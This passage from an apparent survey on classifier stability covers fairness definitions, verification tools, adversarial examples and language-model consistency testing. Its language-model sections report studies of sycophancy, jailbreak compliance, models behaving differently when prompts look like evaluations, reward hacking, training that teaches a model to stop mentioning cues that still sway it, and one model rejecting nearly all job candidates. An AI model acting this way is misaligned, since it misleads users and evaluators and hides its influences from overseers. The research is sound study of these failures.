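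The theorem does not apply to real populations, where women and men differ in other respects. If a bank decides by income alone and men earn more on average, it approves a larger share of men, even though changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. The bank's classifier is therefore stable but has unequal approval rates. An unstable classifier can still have equal rates.

Dwork and colleagues calculate how much approval rates can differ between two groups under their version of individual fairness. The largest possible difference equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move along the scale of creditworthiness for the group to have the same distribution as the other. If this distance is 0.1, a fair classifier can approve up to 10 percentage points more of one group than of the other. If the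 groups have similar distributions of creditworthiness, individual fairness guarantees nearly equal rates.

Equal rates across groups and individual fairness conflict when the groups are very different. Suppose nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores and most other people have high ones. To equalize the rates, the bank would have to treat the minority's members like people with high scores. Individual fairness would then require it to treat everyone else with a low score the same way, so it would end up treating everybody alike. Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the rates equal but requires similar treatment only within each group, which amounts to removing the other group's members from A(x).

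They also show how a bank could abuse equal approval rates. It could approve minority applicants at the same rate as the majority but deliberately choose the least qualified, then use their defaults to justify refusing the group in future. Individual fairness forbids this because the bank would be refusing the minority applicants who are closest, by the distance measure, to the majority applicants it approves.

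### When another feature stands in for the sensitive one

The most common objection to causal discrimination as a measure of fairness is that a classifier can discriminate without using the sensitive feature. Suppose a bank refuses everyone from certain neighbourhoods where mostly people of one race live, a practice known in the United States as redlining. Changing an applicant's race in the data does not change the decision, so the classifier is perfectly stable. Galhotra and colleagues mention software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It did not use race explicitly, but its choices often excluded minority neighbourhoods.

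Deleting the sensitive feature doesn't help, because other features, such as a person's neighbourhood, still carry the information. With enough data about a person, combinations of features that reveal it are hard even to recognise. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends on Facebook.

This objection concerns the choice of A(x) and doesn't affect the identity between fairness and stability. A developer can add the neighbourhood to the features that the imaginary attacker controls, so that a stable classifier can't use the neighbourhood either. But the classifier then also loses legitimate information, such as what the neighbourhood reveals about the value of a house that secures the loan, and many other features may raise the same problem. A distance like the one Dwork and colleagues propose is more flexible.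 It can place two people with the same ability to repay close together even if they live in different neighbourhoods, while leaving the classifier free to use the neighbourhood in other ways.

Ignoring a sensitive feature can cause unfairness. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's most talented students go into finance. An employer who looks only for finance graduates and ignores group membership will miss the best minority candidates. A talented minority engineer should instead be compared with a talented majority finance graduate. A classifier's decision should not have to stay the same here when only group membership changes, because that change produces a majority engineer, who is not similar in the relevant sense.

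### When changing one feature describes nobody

A related objection is that changing one feature alone may produce an impossible person. Sex and race influence other features, so someone of another race would probably also have had a different education or address. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can create unrealistic people, for example by changing a person's age without adjusting their level of education to match.

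*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a prediction as counterfactually fair if its probabilities would be the same had the person belonged to another group and all the consequences of that difference had followed. Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations that specify which features influence which others.

Their example is a car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars. So do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anybody else. To put numbers on this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer can't see, and let A be 1 for members of this race and 0 for others. The insurer can see X = U + A, the driver's liking for red. Compare two pricing rules for a driver with U = 2 and A = 1:

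| Version of the driver | A | X | Surcharge if X > 2.5 | Surcharge if X − A > 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| Only race changed | 0 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Race and its effects changed | 0 | 2 | no | no |

The first rule ignores race and passes the test for causal discrimination, because the first two rows agree. But it charges this driver extra for a taste that has nothing to do with accidents in their case, and it is not counterfactually fair, because its output changes in the third row. The second rule uses race to remove race's influence on X, which leaves only the aggressiveness U. It is counterfactually fair, because the first and third rows agree, but it fails the test for causal discrimination.

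Both are still forms of stability in this example. The set A(x) contains the second row for causal discrimination and the third row for counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness corresponds less closely to stability when the causal model leaves some uncertainty about U. The imagined person is then a range of possible inputs with different probabilities instead of a single input, and Kusner and colleagues compare the probabilities of predictions rather than labels.

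The weak point of counterfactual fairness is the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every feature cannot settle which equations are right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that people must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what to hold fixed in them. A developer who checks only for causal discrimination avoids these assumptions but makes a stronger one, that changing a person's protected attribute would change nothing else about them.

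Kusner and colleagues tested their method on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these scores. A model with every feature had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised this to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Under the assumed causal model, the model without race and sex was still unfair with respect to race, because the scores it used depended on race.

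### Who decides which people are similar?

All these versions of A(x) depend on somebody's judgement about who deserves the same treatment. Dwork and colleagues consider this one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They propose making the distance public and open to debate, and expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation would often supply it. They point out that banks already use such a measure when they rely on credit scores, though usually without explaining it. If experts have to judge pairs of people one by one, another problem is building a good distance from as few judgements as possible.

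Measured fairness depends strongly on how similarity is defined. For the Adult dataset, Ranzato and colleagues treated people as similar if their ages were at most 3.95 years apart, a threshold that came from a round number on a rescaled age axis, not from any view about age discrimination. On the Health dataset, an ordinary random forest was fair on 47.7% of test inputs when similar people could differ slightly in numerical features, but on only 7.8% when they could differ in sex and age group.

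Causal discrimination requires only a list of sensitive features, but the score also depends on which features are listed. For the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested on census data, the causal score was 11.2% for gender, 52.5% for gender and race together, and 77.2% when they added marital status. Adding a feature cannot lower the score, because A(x) keeps all the earlier versions and gains new ones.

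Security researchers also have to choose A(x), but running the changed programs can expose a bad choice. For fairness, the choice rests on a moral or legal judgment that two people deserve the same answer, which no experiment can confirm. A proof of fairness is as rigorous as a proof of stability, but what it means for the people concerned depends on that judgment, which the proof assumes.

### Verification since 2025

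Recent tools mostly keep this framework and make it more informative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes verifying individual fairness as a search for two similar people whose outcomes differ by more than a tolerance. Finding one such pair proves that a classifier is unfair in at least one case, but doesn't show how often it is unfair.

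In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) measure how often tree ensembles violate fairness. They count a violation only if the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the first person in the pair exceeds a threshold κ. In one example, three trees give a loan applicant a total score of 2.27, which corresponds to a confidence of 91%, so this applicant can be the first person in a violation if κ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95. The threshold also allows people connected by a chain of similar people to receive different labels, because a region of low confidence can separate the labels. The region in which Leino and colleagues' network refuses to answer serves the same purpose.

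Their tool, BoxQTE, looks for pairs of boxes that contain similar people but get different labels from the tree ensemble, and adds up the sizes of the affected regions. The user can stop at any time and get a guaranteed range for the share that is fair. For example, suppose BoxQTE has checked half of the region where the ensemble's predictions are confident, and found violations in a tenth of the whole region. Between 40% and 90% of the region is then fair. On five datasets, with ensembles of 50 trees, BoxQTE outperformed a method that was adapted from neural networks and gives only a lower limit. It also found unfair pairs more efficiently than Themis and other testing tools. Its percentages are shares of the input space, so they may differ greatly from the share of real people affected, as may Calzavara and colleagues' results on random inputs.

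*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) objects that tests based on pairs of people don't distinguish violations by how much harm they risk. It uses formal methods to certify fairness and to explain the causes of systematic violations. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from an untrained neural network that is provably fair and keeps the guarantee during training, which avoids having to search the finished classifier for violations. Fairness is also easier to verify in an untrained network than in a trained one. The resulting networks were provably fair for all inputs on every dataset tested.

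## Do language models give the same answer when only an irrelevant detail changes?

Language models often change their answers when someone edits a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a job applicant's name or the user's own opinion. The condition g(z) = g(x) applies here too, with A(x) as the set of prompts that differ from x only in such details. But a language model returns text instead of a label, and its answer to the same prompt can vary between runs, so researchers first have to decide what counts as the same answer. All the results below come from tests on selected prompts, so none of them proves that a model is stable on all of A(x).

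### Tests that don't need a correct answer

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output would be, which makes errors hard to spot. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits a researcher named Chen with a way around this, called metamorphic testing. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies the idea to language models. For two inputs, the requirement has the form:

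**if x and z satisfy the input relation, then f(x) and f(z) must satisfy the output relation.**

Stability is the case where the input relation is "z belongs to A(x)" and the output relation is "equal". For example, replacing a word in a film review with a synonym should not change whether a model rates the review as positive. The tester can check this without knowing the correct rating.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a similar test into CheckList, a tool for testing language software. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. An invariance test edits an input without changing its correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, and a directional expectation test checks that the prediction changes in a particular way. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user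 study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A newer tool, *LLMORPH* (2026), automates 36 of the 191 relations its developers have collected for language models.

### Comparing answers that vary from run to run

Suppose a model recommends an applicant for interview in 70% of runs, whichever name is on the résumé. A tester who runs the model once with each of two names has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting different answers. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show that the name affected the recommendation.

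Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compare rates instead. They choose a property that each response either has or lacks, such as recommending an interview, and run the model N times on each prompt:

**p_x = (number of responses to x that have the property) / N.**

The model is stable in this respect if the true rates behind p_x and p_z are equal for every z in A(x). This resembles the fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, which also compares probabilities. In an example from Imran and colleagues, a model picks an option in 40% of runs when the prompt hints at it, but in 5% without the hint. Measured rates can differ by chance even when the detail has no effect. With 100 runs per version and a true rate of 70%, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points can easily arise this way.

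Averages over many prompts can hide changes in opposite directions, as with the bank that approved equal shares of women and men. Imran and colleagues therefore check whether the hint changed the answer to each question, and count changes towards the hinted answer separately from changes away from it.

A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes. It misses smaller changes, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found real effects much easier to detect when they compared the probabilities of all possible answers. One of their measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For free text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts each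 response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then estimates how far the responses have shifted and whether chance could explain the shift.

### When any edit changes the answer

Even a real change in a model's answers may have little to do with the detail the tester meant to change. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

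They therefore recommend making two edits to every prompt, the one under study and a paraphrase that changes about as many words. The detail matters in its own right only if the first edit has a larger effect than the second. They applied this method to data from an earlier study that had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method did detect a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

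If the wording of a question should not affect the diagnosis, then A(x) also includes paraphrases, and DeepSeek-R1 is unstable under both kinds of edit. The comparison only weakens the case that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Some of the changed answers may also come from ordinary variation between runs, which a tester can measure by repeating the unchanged prompt.

### Names on job applications

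Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago published in 2004, résumés with typically White names received 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) adapted this design to language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names to signal race and sex, and told each model to decide whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about two percentage points.

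The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With a description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the three models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

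Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The tested edit stayed the same while the rest of the prompt changed, so a model that passes with one prompt may fail with an untested one.

The name's effect on decisions was visible only in comparisons between paired résumés, not in the models' explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the name, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

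Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications each. They found that the direction of the bias reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured White names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black names tended to favour female ones. Names for such tests must be chosen carefully, because a particular name may suggest more than race or sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, so a few unusual names have less influence.

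As with redlining, other details can stand in for race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead listed membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges. The researchers therefore edited the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while it reads the prompt:

1. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction u associated with race.
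2. They calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u.
3. Whenever the model processes text, they replace its activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where u has length 1.

If the two groups average 3 and 1 along this direction, every text gets the value 2, and later layers can no longer use this number to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for sex. In the four open models they edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the gaps caused by college membership, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Information about race may remain in other parts of the activations, so the edit does not guarantee equal treatment.

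### The user's opinion

Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) measured this using MMLU questions to which they added a user's preference for a wrong answer. Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided it 86% of the time.

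These figures include ordinary mistakes as well as instability, since a model may choose the wrong answer without any suggestion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) excludes those mistakes by using only questions that a model answers correctly without a cue. It tests four kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, on models from six families. Models trained as assistants followed the cue on between 4% and 98% of these questions, depending on the model and the cue.

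### Requests that a model should refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may comply if the user surrounds the request with other text, for example by presenting it as fiction. Such an attempt is called a jailbreak. The aim is closer to one-sided stability, because the danger is that a refusal turns into help. Testers also measure how often a model answers harmless requests, much as malware researchers report false positives.

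Irpan and colleagues applied jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a public set of harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 68% of cases. It complied in 47% of cases on a second set, which contained jailbreak attempts collected by other researchers. A real attacker could also keep rewording a request until the model complies.

### Prompts that look like an evaluation

Safety tests are a poor guide to a model's everyday behaviour if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. To check for this, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two versions of each of 20 requests. They presented each version as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and with neither context. They ran each prompt seven times, which gave 840 responses per model.

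The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Framing | Refused | Helped with something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| No context | 47.5% | 6.4% |

Chance could explain the difference in refusals between the evaluation and the live user, but probably not the difference in harmful help. Three models from other developers did the opposite, refusing 9 to 20 points more often with a live user. OLMo also refused more often with a live user before it was trained as an assistant, so this training seems to have reversed the effect.

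This was a pilot study, and the contrast between developers depends on which model judges the responses. The first judged whether each response had helped with the harmful task. When Burnat and Davidson replaced it with a model that looks for unsafe content, most of the contrast disappeared. They also have not yet tested whether the framing changes responses more than a paraphrase does, so general sensitivity to wording could account for some of the effect.

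### Training a model to ignore the detail

Consistency training tries to remove this kind of instability by using a model's own behaviour as the example to follow. The most common version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works as follows:

1. Take a plain prompt x and an altered version z, for instance with a user's opinion added.
2. Record the model's answer y to the plain prompt.
3. Train the model to give the answer y to z, by minimising −log P(y | z).

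Developers don't need to know the correct answer, only which details the model should ignore. Irpan and colleagues compare BCT with their own method, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the model to make its internal activations for the altered prompt z resemble those for the plain prompt x. It does this by minimising the average squared distance between them at the end of the prompt, where the two texts are identical. The researchers first tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the altered one. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

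The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained separate versions of the model against sycophancy (first two rows) and jailbreaks (last two rows).

| | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| MMLU accuracy without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
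| Answered harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The open Gemma models, which had been more sycophantic, improved more. For Gemma 3 27B, avoidance rose from 68% to about 80% with either method, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. Against jailbreaks, BCT was far more effective than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. That row covers only 105 requests, all chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would notice less of a change. The training examples contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless ones would reduce the side effect.

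Training on the model's own answers also avoids a loss of accuracy. When the researchers instead trained Gemini against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy dropped from 90% to 66%.

Some of the benefit comes from additional training of any kind. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), BCT raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 49% to 87%, but ordinary training on following instructions raised it to 65%, so about 40% of the gain did not depend on consistency training. Sycophancy got worse on one measure with every method, including those that work on activations.

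### When the plain answer is already bad

Consistency training aims for stability rather than robustness, so it can only be as good as the model's answers to plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the plain answers are poor. They first trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, which made the models confirm wrong answers too. ACT then raised sycophancy by another 19 percentage points on average. Sycophancy also rose by 10 points after BCT, but that rise could be due to chance. The plain answers were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the sycophancy.

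The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that this behaviour was easier to remove because it took many forms, while the sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of praise and agreement. Sycophancy rose little in models that had already been through standard assistant training. Averaged across the study's methods, the rise was 20 points in Llama models without this training and roughly zero in those with it.

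### Hidden influence

BCT trains a model to reproduce an entire plain response, which doesn't mention the user's opinion. Imran and colleagues found that this can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences its answer. Among cases where a cue had changed the answer, BCT sharply lowered the share of responses that mentioned the cue in both models they tested. This makes the remaining influence harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

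Their alternative trains only on rates. The model answers each prompt 128 times, and each response to the altered prompt gets the reward

**−(p_z − p_x)(T − p_z),**

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, the model chose the hinted option in 40% of runs with the hint and 5% without it. Following the hint then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, while ignoring it earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward shrinks to zero as the rates become equal, and it doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the hint.

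Rate matching reduced the influence of the kind of cue used in training less than BCT did. For other kinds of cue, it worked as well as BCT in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and better in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where BCT brought no clear improvement on average. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, except for the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b. It needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but far more computation per question.

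### Cues that move and attackers that adapt

As with malware detectors trained on known attacks, the protection may not extend to changes that were absent from training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, attribute some of the failures to BCT's fixed set of example answers. In their version, the model generates its own answer to the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the model then reads the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each word of that answer.

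Across three models, the new training method lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. After the new training, every model gave matching answers to the plain and altered prompts in more than 88% of cases. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by about 7 points at most.

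Han and colleagues then trained another model to write jailbreaks against each defended model. This attacker succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against undefended models, but on about 1% or less against models defended with the new method. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT, so it is unclear how much the new method improves on it. A different attacker might succeed more often.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four consistency training methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four made the models follow a user's wrong suggestions less often, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and a related method removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made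 Llama slightly worse than before training.

The researchers also took a few model components that carry a cue's influence to the answer and reset them to the values they would have had without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore weakened the cue's effect without removing the mechanism behind it.

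Placing the suggestion at four positions during BCT extended the protection to suggestions at the end of the prompt. But in Llama, it also halved the protection against suggestions at the beginning.

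## What can still go wrong when a classifier is stable?

A classifier can be proven to keep its prediction on every input in A(x) and still be wrong. Some of those inputs may have a different correct label from x, attackers may make changes that A(x) leaves out, or the original prediction may have been wrong.

### When the right answer changes

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. A classifier is too sensitive if its prediction changes when the input is altered in a way that doesn't affect the correct label, and excessively invariant if its prediction stays the same when an alteration does change the correct label. Most research on evasion covers only the first kind.

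They demonstrated the second kind with an invertible neural network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Only 1,000 of the numbers, one per label, determine the prediction. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as some standard networks. They also searched for the same failure in an ordinary network and found it.

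Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the labels but not for using all the relevant information. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes the relevant information into the numbers that determine the prediction.

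These images can differ from the originals by any amount, so they don't contradict a proof that covers only small changes. The proof itself becomes harmful when A(x) contains an input with a different correct label. Suppose a program is malicious exactly when x₁ is above 10, and x₂ is irrelevant. The program (12, 7) is malicious, and an attacker can easily raise x₂ by 3. If A(x) allows every feature to change by up to the same limit, no limit works:

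| Limit | Covers the attack (12, 10)? | Includes the harmless program (10, 7)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |

With a limit of 3, a detector that correctly flags (12, 7) can be stable at that point only if it also flags the harmless (10, 7). Separate limits, such as 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, solve the problem here. Nobody knows how to write down such limits for images.

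*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any classification task, finding a distance that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the task perfectly. Anyone who had such a distance could keep one example of each label and correctly label every new input by finding the nearest example.

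### Certified classifiers that missed visible changes

Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then made the test image look more like that training image, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. By this measure, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

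The researchers then gave the edited images to a classifier from earlier work. Its developers had proved that it gave the original label to at least 87% of test images under any change of this size. On the automatically edited images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the manually edited images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that changes of up to 0.4 never turn one digit into another.

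Networks built to resist attacks did worse than an undefended one at matching people's labels for changed images. In another test, a program changed only about 26 of 784 pixels on average. On the images that people then relabeled, the undefended network gave the same new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the five defended networks. Training against larger changes made networks miss more of the changes that people saw.

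Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the digits in MNIST are centred and cleaned up, and incidental features predict their labels. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Most pixels are almost black or almost white, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one past the midpoint, and the count barely changes. A classifier that relies on this count can therefore be accurate and stable, even though the count isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

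### Later work on both kinds of error

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a digit classifier against both errors at once. They combined ordinary attack images, which keep their labels, with 500 images of edited digits that people had relabelled.

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Agreement with people on label-changing edits |
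|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both errors | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training against both errors was a compromise and did not improve every measure. The last two columns are based on 100 images each, so small differences may be due to chance. The labels mattered a great deal, since retraining the ordinary classifier on the edited images with their original labels reduced its accuracy on unchanged images to 7.9%.

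Colour photographs have the same problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. It classified 93.68% of unchanged test images correctly, and 73.71% after an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer showed a recognisable example of their original label. In 39% of those cases, the network and most of the people chose the same label in place of the original.

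Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that people would reach only about 90% on the full set, and their extrapolations suggest that accuracy would also level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. The human study was small, but it shows that some of the measured failures came from the choice of A(x). People can also often notice changes of this size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised images with changes of 8 steps as altered more than 80% of the time.

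For text, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two errors fickleness and obstinacy. A program can produce tests for obstinacy by replacing a word with its opposite or adding "not". The paper's training method made language classifiers more robust to both errors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found a related weakness in newer models. The stronger models handled rewording well, but when an edit made a question's premise impossible, every model tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

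In fairness problems, A(x) is too large if it includes a group difference that should affect the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have information about such differences but default to treating everyone the same. Models did better when they had to identify the relevant differences before answering.

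### Does the set fit the threat?

A(x) can also leave out the changes that attackers make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on defences against small changes was not designed for a specific security problem. They describe someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A proof that covers only changes too small to notice gives no protection against these changes.

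They distinguish attackers by what they can submit:

- a change to a given input that nobody can notice;
- a change to a given input that preserves its content, as with the boxing match;
- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input with certain content, such as a program that does a particular kind of damage;
- any input at all.

Stability fits the first two best because it always compares a changed input with an original x, and newly written malware has no original.

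Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, and to give at least one realistic case that motivates these assumptions. If the attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a wrong prediction, a stable classifier won't help much. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that were presented as realistic and finds that some would not achieve what a real attacker wants.

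Anyone proposing a particular A(x) then has to show that the set contains the changes attackers can afford to make, and that these changes leave the correct label unchanged. Chen and colleagues' survey of prices for Twitter accounts is one kind of evidence for the first claim. The second may require human judges or tests of the changed programs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recommends making the permitted distance as large as possible without changing the classes. This rule addresses only the correct label, and Goodfellow calls attacks limited by a distance a "toy game" for basic research, not a model of real threats.

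Critics also point out that real attackers seldom use researchers' mathematical methods. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector in practice. This doesn't weaken a proof of stability, which covers every attack within A(x), however the attacker finds it. The paper's more serious objection is that network traffic features depend on one another, so many of the feature vectors in a simple A(x) correspond to no possible traffic.

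### When attackers learn something new

A proof remains true when attackers gain a new ability, but it no longer covers everything they can do. For example, if short Twitter names became cheap, Chen and colleagues would have to treat name length as a feature that attackers can change freely, then retrain and reverify their classifier. Likewise, a monotonic detector can lose its guarantee if attackers find one new way to lower a single feature.

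The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that if attackers stick to a fixed method, the defender can collect examples and train a new classifier to recognise them. This stops working once the attackers adapt to the new classifier. A proof of stability holds whoever moves first, as long as the attackers stay within A(x).

Developers can also make attacks harder by changing the detector often. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers attacks especially impractical against detectors that change over time. But each retrained detector is a new function, so a proof that the old one was stable doesn't apply to it.

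A developer could prepare for new abilities by choosing a larger A(x), as long as the extra inputs have the same correct label.

### Robust detectors that miss new attacks

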